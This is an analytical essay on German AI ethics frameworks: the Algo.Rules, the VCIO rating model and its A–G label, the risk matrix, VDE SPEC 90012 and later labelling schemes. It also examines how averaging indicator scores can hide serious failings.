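The hospital-bed software from Müller-Eiselt's lecture is a good test case because the choice between its four possible goals can decide who gets a bed. Suppose one bed is free tonight. An elderly man with pneumonia needs it now, and another patient is due tomorrow for a planned operation that earns the hospital much more. Software designed to keep wards full gives the man the bed because it would otherwise be empty overnight. Software designed to provide the best care also gives it to him, because his case is more urgent. If the goal is billing, the software keeps the bed for the operation. If the goal is reputation, the result depends on what the hospital thinks outsiders notice, and a hospital that advertises low death rates might avoid a frail patient.

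Rule 3 makes this choice visible by requiring the hospital to write down the software's goal before using it. The German text also requires the hospital to record *Werteabwägungen*, the trade-offs it made between values. The English version is weaker because it mentions only "underlying values", so a hospital could write "quality and efficiency" without admitting that it had traded one off against the other.

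The guide for developers, Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Praxisleitfaden zu den Algo.Rules* (2020), makes such evasion harder. In it, Michael Puntschuh and Lajla Fetic tell teams to ask which goals conflict, which results they want to avoid, and which financial or institutional incentives influenced the goals. To answer honestly, a hospital that had chosen billing would have to mention its financial incentive.

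Patients might not see that answer. Rule 6 lists what the hospital must publish, and the goals are not on the list. A patient could still ask under rule 9, which in the German text covers the weighing of interests behind a particular decision. Under rule 2, the hospital could not then blame the nurse who followed the software's recommendation.

The rules don't specify which goal the hospital should choose or who should choose it. On his slide, Müller-Eiselt excludes programmers and data scientists from that choice, but the rules don't name anyone else to make it. A hospital that put billing first could still appoint a responsible manager, label the software, explain it clearly and answer every complaint. Rule 8 would require it to obey the law and correct any "negative impact", but contains no standard for deciding whether a longer wait for the man with pneumonia counts as one.

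Having to write the goal down is still useful. Few hospital boards would want to sign a document that puts bills before care, and a regulator who obtained one would know what to investigate. Müller-Eiselt relied on public and political debate, one of the four proposals he had made with Dräger, to settle what the goal should be.

### Guides for developers and public administration

The two organisations believed that many earlier catalogues had failed because their drafters had thought too little about how to put them into practice. So they produced guides for different groups, starting in June 2020 with the one by Puntschuh and Fetic. It begins with a test of relevance, in which teams estimate how much harm a system could do and how far people depend on it, for example whether they can avoid its decision or have it reversed. A checklist for each rule follows.

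Puntschuh and Fetic also appeal to self-interest, arguing that following the rules prevents expensive mistakes, wins customers' trust and attracts staff. They cite a 2019 survey by Doteveryone, a London organisation, in which about 60 percent of AI developers had doubts about the effects of their products and 78 percent wanted practical help in thinking about those effects. The survey is evidence that developers wanted a guide, but not that customers are more likely to buy a system that follows the rules.

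The guide also makes two rather absolute rules easier to apply. Rule 6 requires a system's decisions to be comprehensible "always", which is hard to achieve with large neural networks. Puntschuh and Fetic accept three ways of meeting it: a model simple enough to understand, a general explanation of how the system works, or an explanation of an individual decision afterwards. Rule 7 requires control over a system, which they divide into the ability to adjust it and to switch it off. A hospital would need to know in advance who may switch off the bed software and how staff would assign patients without it.

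By design, the Algo.Rules give no detailed path to compliance. Most of the checklist consists of open questions, such as what conflicts between goals might arise, and a team can tick the box even after a poor discussion. Teams may also start with whichever rule promises "quick wins", although, according to the guide, the rules achieve their purpose only together.

The second guide, Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Handreichung für die digitale Verwaltung*, followed later in 2020 and is for public authorities. It describes eleven roles, from the head of an authority to the people affected, and divides a project into planning, development and use. It goes further than the Algo.Rules do on goals, because planners have to explain how each goal serves the public interest and whether there are "red lines" they must not cross. This requirement would make it harder for a public hospital to defend billing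 as the main goal, but the hospital would still have to choose between full wards, which save public money, and better care for each patient.

### Use and mere mention

The guide for authorities illustrates its advice with three existing systems. The first is an Austrian program that estimates jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorts them into three groups, with most support intended for the middle group. It could have affected about 1.2 million people a year, but it was provisionally halted in August 2020 because of criticism. The second helps the police in North Rhine-Westphalia predict where burglaries and car thefts are likely. The third is Bobbi, a chatbot that answers questions about Berlin's public services.

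Work on all three systems began years before the Algo.Rules existed, so none of them is an example of an authority applying the rules. The guide does not endorse the systems or claim that they meet every ethical standard. The systems show what problems an authority may encounter, but not whether the rules would have helped to solve them.

The clearest use of the rules by outsiders is in teaching. *Algo.Rules*, a worksheet on the Viennese teachers' site lehrerweb.wien, accompanies the film *Coded Bias* and has pupils read and summarise the nine rules. The Futurium, a Berlin museum about the future, presents the rules in *How do we get ethics factored into the coding*, and a European Commission platform hosts an English copy. The museum and the platform helped publicise the rules, but neither is evidence that a company or authority built a system differently because of them. Some may have done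 so without announcing it, since the open licence allows anyone to copy and adapt the text.

### The objection that nobody enforces such rules

Voluntary guidelines were already attracting criticism. In *Viel Lärm um Wenig* ("Much ado about little", 2020), Veronika Thiel reported that a search she carried out for the watchdog AlgorithmWatch had found 109 sets of guidelines by October 2019, from 95 companies, associations, governments and other bodies. She judged that 32 of them, such as companies' pledges about their own conduct, ought to have some mechanism for putting them into practice. Only three clearly had one, while four more mentioned some form of oversight whose powers were unclear.

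That makes seven out of 32, or 22 percent. Thiel also gives the share of all 109, 6 percent, but this is a harsher measure because it counts documents she did not expect to bind anyone. She blames the pressure to make quick profits. Her example is Apple, which belonged to an industry partnership committed to protecting privacy while its staff listened to recordings of users' requests to Siri. According to Thiel, Apple stopped only when it was threatened with a class action.

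Her article does not mention the Algo.Rules, and its figures do not apply to them directly. The foundation was not making a promise about its own software, and it had no members to expel or licences to withdraw. But the underlying objection applies fully to the rules. Rohde had made much the same point about the ACM's principles two years earlier, asking why anyone with a commercial interest in skipping lengthy tests should follow them.

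The two organisations' answer is in the preamble, which calls the rules a basis for implementing and enforcing legal requirements. The launch post refers specifically to existing law. A ban on discrimination, for instance, does little for a rejected applicant who doesn't know that software assessed her. A label, a record of the system's goals, a named person in charge and access for outside auditors would help her lawyer or a regulator enforce the ban.

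This is a good argument for what the rules require, but a weaker one for making them voluntary. A company that discriminates has the least reason to produce evidence against itself, so the rules work as preparation for law only if lawmakers eventually make such duties compulsory. The EU's AI Act has since done that for many high-risk systems, though the overlap doesn't show that the Algo.Rules influenced the Act.

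Thiel and the foundation take similar positions on public purchasing as another way to get companies to follow the rules. Thiel notes that governments could refuse to buy software from companies that ignore ethical rules. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's guide for authorities advises them to set binding design requirements and to consider ethical questions as early as the call for tenders. A supplier that signed a contract with such requirements would be legally bound to follow the rules, even without a new law. The authority would still have to specify what counts as "comprehensible" or "manageable", because otherwise a supplier could claim that almost any system met the terms.

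## Making principles measurable: "From Principles to Practice"

The Bertelsmann Stiftung acknowledged in *From principles to practice*, a 2020 article accompanying a report of the same name, that vague terms cause trouble well beyond public contracts. People understand values such as transparency and justice in many different ways, so developers don't know exactly what to build, and oversight bodies have nothing definite to check. The foundation counted its own Algo.Rules among the many initiatives that still had to put their principles into practice.

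*From Principles to Practice*, the AI Ethics Impact Group's report, has 17 authors. The Bertelsmann Stiftung led the group together with VDE, the German association of electrical engineers, which also helps draft technical standards. The other members were computer scientists, philosophers and technology researchers from several German universities and from iRights.Lab. Sebastian Hallensleben of VDE and Carla Hustedt were responsible for the publication.

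Müller-Eiselt did not co-write the report, and it does not mention him. Hustedt's project belonged to his Megatrends programme, so he was presumably her superior, but that is no reason to attribute the group's arguments to him.

The group considered and rejected two other ways of making AI ethical. Andreas Kaminski, one of the authors, gives the reasons in *Putting Ethics into Practice in Artificial Intelligence*, an article by HLRS, the Stuttgart computing centre where he worked. Building moral rules into the software would require international agreement on those rules for every use, which he thought impossible. Ethics boards inside companies could quickly become a formality. The group wanted something that outsiders could measure and enforce, so it proposed a method for rating values, a label that shows the ratings, and a matrix for deciding how good the ratings need to be.

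### From a value to a letter

The rating method is the VCIO model, which stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables. A value is a general ethical concern, such as transparency. Criteria define what fulfils or violates it. Since assessors usually can't observe directly whether a system meets a criterion, they use indicators, which in the report are questions. The observables are the possible answers, ranked from best to worst.

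For transparency, the AI Ethics Impact Group proposes three criteria: disclosure of the data's origin, disclosure of the model's properties, and access to this information. One indicator for the first criterion is whether the data's origin is documented. The best answer is that the developer logs all training and operating data and tracks every version. A middling answer is that someone else, such as the data supplier, does this, and the worst is that nobody does. An assessor answers this question and eleven others about transparency, then combines the answers into one letter, with A for complete or almost complete fulfilment.

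The indicators can be combined in two obvious ways. A teacher who averages a B and a D gives a C, so the good result makes up for the bad one. Water inspectors lower a lake's rating if it has too much phosphate, however good its salt level is. The group recommended the inspectors' method, in which a system must reach a minimum on every indicator to earn a given letter. It argued that every indicator is necessary and none can replace another. For example, checking a system for bias is useless if the developer does nothing about the bias found.

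The disadvantage is that a developer whose system has a B gains nothing by improving just one indicator. The group suggested adding a plus sign to reward such improvements.

Nobody can calculate a rating from the report, however, because the group did not decide which answers earn which letter. It left this to negotiations among everyone concerned, and admitted that its tables were neither complete nor detailed enough to use directly.

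These negotiations would involve moral choices as well as technical details. The group borrows an example from Christoph Hubig, a philosopher and co-author whose earlier work provided the basis for the model. People who drink from a lake and people who fish in it all want good water quality, but a low phosphate level is better for drinking water than for the fish. A more accurate measurement would not settle which level is right. Similarly, the group says, nobody can deduce the indicators for justice from the word "justice", and each step from value to observable involves a further moral choice. People using the model may still disagree about values, but they have to say which question or which answer they disagree about.

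### Six letters instead of one seal

The proposed label looks like the European energy label for household appliances. It rates transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability separately, on a scale of five to seven levels (A to G at most). There is no overall grade, so a buyer can see, for example, that a system protects privacy well but does badly on justice, which a simple seal of approval would hide.

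According to the foundation, the six values came from an analysis of more than 100 ethics guidelines. *Operationalising Trust* (Hallensleben, 2023), presented at a summer school, includes a table that covers only 21 documents. Seventeen of them mention privacy, and the same number mention accountability and fairness. But the group did not simply choose the most popular values. Twelve documents mention human oversight, yet it did not get its own letter. Only one mentions hidden costs such as the poorly paid work of labelling data, yet the group included these under justice.

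The group had not decided who should award the letters. Its first idea was that manufacturers could declare levels E to G themselves, while A to D would require an independent assessment. Auditors would then focus on the claims that companies have most reason to exaggerate.

### The risk matrix

A letter alone doesn't show whether a system is good enough for a particular use. To judge that, the group adopted a matrix that the computer scientists Tobias Krafft and Katharina Zweig developed for vzbv in 2019. The horizontal axis shows how much harm a system could do, taking into account fundamental rights, the number of people affected and the effects on society as a whole. The vertical axis shows how much people depend on the system's decision. They depend on it less if a human makes the final choice, if they can avoid the system or switch to another, and if they can have a wrong decision corrected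 quickly.

The two axes together produce five classes.

| Class | Kind of use | What the group recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little potential harm and little dependence | No ethics rating |
| 1 | Harm and dependence above a first threshold | A way to test the system from outside, and an explanation of its role in the decision |
| 2 | Greater harm and dependence | Disclosure of the input data to people chosen by the regulator, and claims about quality that others can verify |
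| 3 | Very great potential harm, or use without people's knowledge | Only decisions that humans can understand, with all information open to checks by experts |
| 4 | Harm too great to accept, as with autonomous weapons | No algorithmic decision-making |

The group expected most systems to fall into class 0. It also showed that the same recommendation algorithm could be near the bottom left of the matrix when used to choose clothing advertisements and near the top right when used to decide who gets access to medicines or therapies.

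The matrix organizes considerations like the four criteria in Müller-Eiselt's lecture more systematically, but it doesn't weight them either. The group admits that the boundaries between classes are vague and leaves regulators to set them, with advice from scientists and the people affected. It rejects the simple formula of multiplying the size of the damage by its probability, because that could rate going out without an umbrella before a storm as highly as a nuclear accident.

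### One program, two uses

The best case for trying out all three tools is the group's example of a program that estimates whether a convicted criminal will reoffend. The program gets the same rating whether it informs a parole hearing or helps officials plan support for people after prison.

The group doesn't rate this program, so suppose that its maker keeps excellent records of the data but lets only selected experts test the model, under a confidentiality agreement. Restricting testing this way is one of the middling answers in the transparency table. If negotiators had decided that it was worth a C, transparency would get a C under the minimum rule, even if the other eleven answers were perfect. Suppose the other five values all get a B.

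Officials now want to use the program to decide who is offered extra job training after release. Someone given a wrong score could lose a place on a course, but they could look for training elsewhere. A regulator might put this use in class 1 and require at least a C for every value, and the program would then pass.

A wrong score at a parole hearing could keep somebody in prison for months, and a prisoner can't choose a different program. The same program fails if the regulator puts this use in class 2 and requires at least a B in everything, a condition the group gives as an example. Its maker would have to open the model to more testers. In class 3, the program would also have to make decisions that humans can understand, which many machine learning methods cannot do.

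But the rating may not be valid for a different use. A program trained on people who have just been arrested may make poor predictions about people leaving prison after ten years. Its documentation would be just as complete, but it would be less reliable and might be less fair. A rating given before anyone knows the use can therefore assess documentation much better than reliability or fairness.

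### VDE SPEC 90012

VDE published a more detailed version of the model in April 2022 as a technical specification, VDE SPEC 90012. Such a specification needs less agreement than a full standard. The consortium that writes it does not have to include everyone with an interest in the subject, and in this case it published no draft for comment.

The specification, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022), lists 17 experts in its project group. Nine worked for BASF, Siemens or SAP, and several others had helped write the 2020 report. That report had called for negotiations with all stakeholders, but no consumer organisation or group representing the people such systems assess took part. Companies know what developers can realistically document, but they also benefit from a scale on which their own products do well.

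The specification has five values instead of six. "Justice" became "fairness", which now also includes environmental sustainability. More importantly, Hauschke and Hildebrandt replaced the minimum rule with an average. An A counts as 0, a B as 1, and so on up to 6 for a G. Assessors average the indicator scores for each criterion, round the result and turn it back into a letter. They average the criteria in the same way to rate each value.

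In the specification's example, an A and a B give (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, which rounds up to 1, or a B, the same result as under the minimum rule. But an A and a G give (0 + 6) / 2 = 3, or a D, whereas the minimum rule would give a G.

Hauschke and Hildebrandt provide a safeguard, the "negative anchor". If an indicator of this type gets a G, the whole criterion gets a G. However, their tables don't mark any indicator as a negative anchor. Even if they did, the safeguard would apply only to the criterion's grade, because there are no anchors when assessors average the criteria.

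Averaging can hide a serious failing. Fairness has three criteria: fairness during development, working conditions in the supply chain, and ecological sustainability. A company that never defined fairness or checked its data for bias could get a G for the first. If it treated its data labellers well and ran its servers on renewable energy, it could get an A for the other two. Its fairness rating would be (6 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 2, a C. By the same calculation, a company that breaks the EU's data protection regulation can get a C for privacy, because compliance is only one of three equally weighted criteria.

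The specification also leaves out the risk matrix and sets no minimum ratings, so companies, users and governments can set their own. Hallensleben, who led the project, told the summer school that acceptable levels are a political decision, which every jurisdiction will make differently. It is reasonable for engineers to leave this decision to others, but until someone makes it, a buyer who sees a C cannot tell whether it is good enough.

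### Documents and effects

Most of the specification's questions are about what developers have written down or which procedures they follow. To get an A for measuring fairness, a company needs several suitable metrics, developed together with the people affected and documented publicly. The rating does not depend on the results, so a company could discover that its program wrongly labels members of one group as dangerous twice as often as other people and still get an A. A product can also get an A for risk assessment if all its risks are well documented, however large they are.

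Some questions do deal with the system itself or its effects, such as whether outsiders could extract personal data from the model and what share of the data centres' energy is renewable. Records are also useful, since an assessor can check them before the system has harmed anyone. The problem is that a customer who sees an A for fairness will probably think the system treats people fairly.

The AI Ethics Impact Group had seen this danger. It warned that judging only the process would invite "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments, so it combined questions about process with requirements for the system. One of these requirements was too strict. To give the best answer about bias in the training data, a developer had to ensure both "demographic parity" and "equality of odds". Demographic parity means that the program labels the same share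 of each group as dangerous. Equality of odds means that it catches the same share of actual reoffenders in each group and wrongly flags the same share of those who don't reoffend.

Suppose 50 percent of one group reoffend and 20 percent of another, and the program flags 70 percent of reoffenders and 20 percent of non-reoffenders in both. It has equality of odds. But it flags 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 20 = 45 percent of the first group and 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 20 = 30 percent of the second, so it doesn't have demographic parity. When the groups reoffend at different rates, a program can meet both conditions only if it flags reoffenders and non-reoffenders equally often, which makes it useless for predicting who will reoffend.

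The 2022 specification avoids this mistake by having the company commit to a definition of fairness. This is more realistic, but it lets the company choose the definition by which others will judge it. For the best ratings, the company must justify its choice publicly, and for an A it must also work out the definition with the people affected.

### Adding principles to the model

*Implementing AI ethics: the VPCIO model* (2025), by Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, is the most detailed response to the averaging problem. Rafaela Hillerbrand also co-wrote the 2020 report, whose model the paper revises. The added P stands for principles, which come between values and criteria. In the new model, a value describes a desirable state, while a principle prescribes how to act. The paper keeps only three values (well-being, justice and understanding) and treats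 privacy, accountability and transparency as principles.

They tested the model on a robot that searches for radioactive hazards and on an app that swaps faces in photographs. In one invented scenario, the robot detects people of colour only 50 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for everyone else. The app produces worse pictures when it swaps the faces of a person of colour and a white person. Both fail the criterion for fairness during development. Martin and her colleagues argue that the robot's failure should count against the whole value of justice, because a person it overlooks may die. For an app used for private entertainment, they think averaging the bad result with the others could be enough, as long as users can still see it.

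Another of their examples shows that averaging can hide a bad result, and that each added level of principles makes this more likely. The robot has only partial protection against cyberattacks, which earns it a D on one indicator. They treat this as a failure of the whole criterion, which also gets a D. But if assessors average the results from there on, the D becomes a C for the principle of robustness, then a B for the broader principle of preventing harm and a B for well-being.

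Martin and colleagues would therefore let assessors decide for each use which indicators are essential, what the lowest acceptable rating is and how many levels up a failure should affect the rating. This solves the problem for the robot but defeats the label's original purpose, because buyers could no longer compare two products rated B if assessors had applied different rules to them. It would be simpler to rate every product the same way and have regulators set minimum ratings for individual indicators in each risk class. The robot would then fail because of its 50 percent detection rate, whatever its average.

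### Labels in use

No product appears to carry the A-to-G label publicly. In 2023 Hallensleben presented plans for an "AI Trust Label", which companies could use after assessing a product themselves or paying for an outside audit. An AI Trust Alliance was to license the label and list the products in a database, but he described the alliance in his slides as "under construction". As of 2026, VDE's web page *When Does Artificial Intelligence Earn Trust?* still offers the specification for free but lists no product with the label. Companies may be using the specification internally, but that doesn't help customers compare products.

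The method is also used in a voluntary standard from the German initiative MISSION KI. VDE developed the standard with the consultancy PwC, the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS and two testing organisations, and presented it in a press release, *Verifiable AI quality* (2025). According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, companies use a VCIO catalogue to rate their own systems. They first analyse what needs protection in the intended use, a task similar to that of the risk matrix. The standard's six dimensions include human oversight, which had no letter on the 2020 label. The evaluation produces a test report, and VDE advertises help with it in *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

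TÜV SÜD (2025), a testing company that had an expert in the 2022 project group, introduced a competing mark for low-risk AI, initially for systems such as energy-saving automatic doors and self-driving transport vehicles in warehouses and factories.

The MISSION KI standard is only for systems below the AI Act's high-risk threshold, whereas in 2020 the group wanted the strictest ratings for uses that can do serious harm. Software that helps a parole board judge whether a prisoner will reoffend generally counts as high-risk under the Act, so the standard does not cover it.
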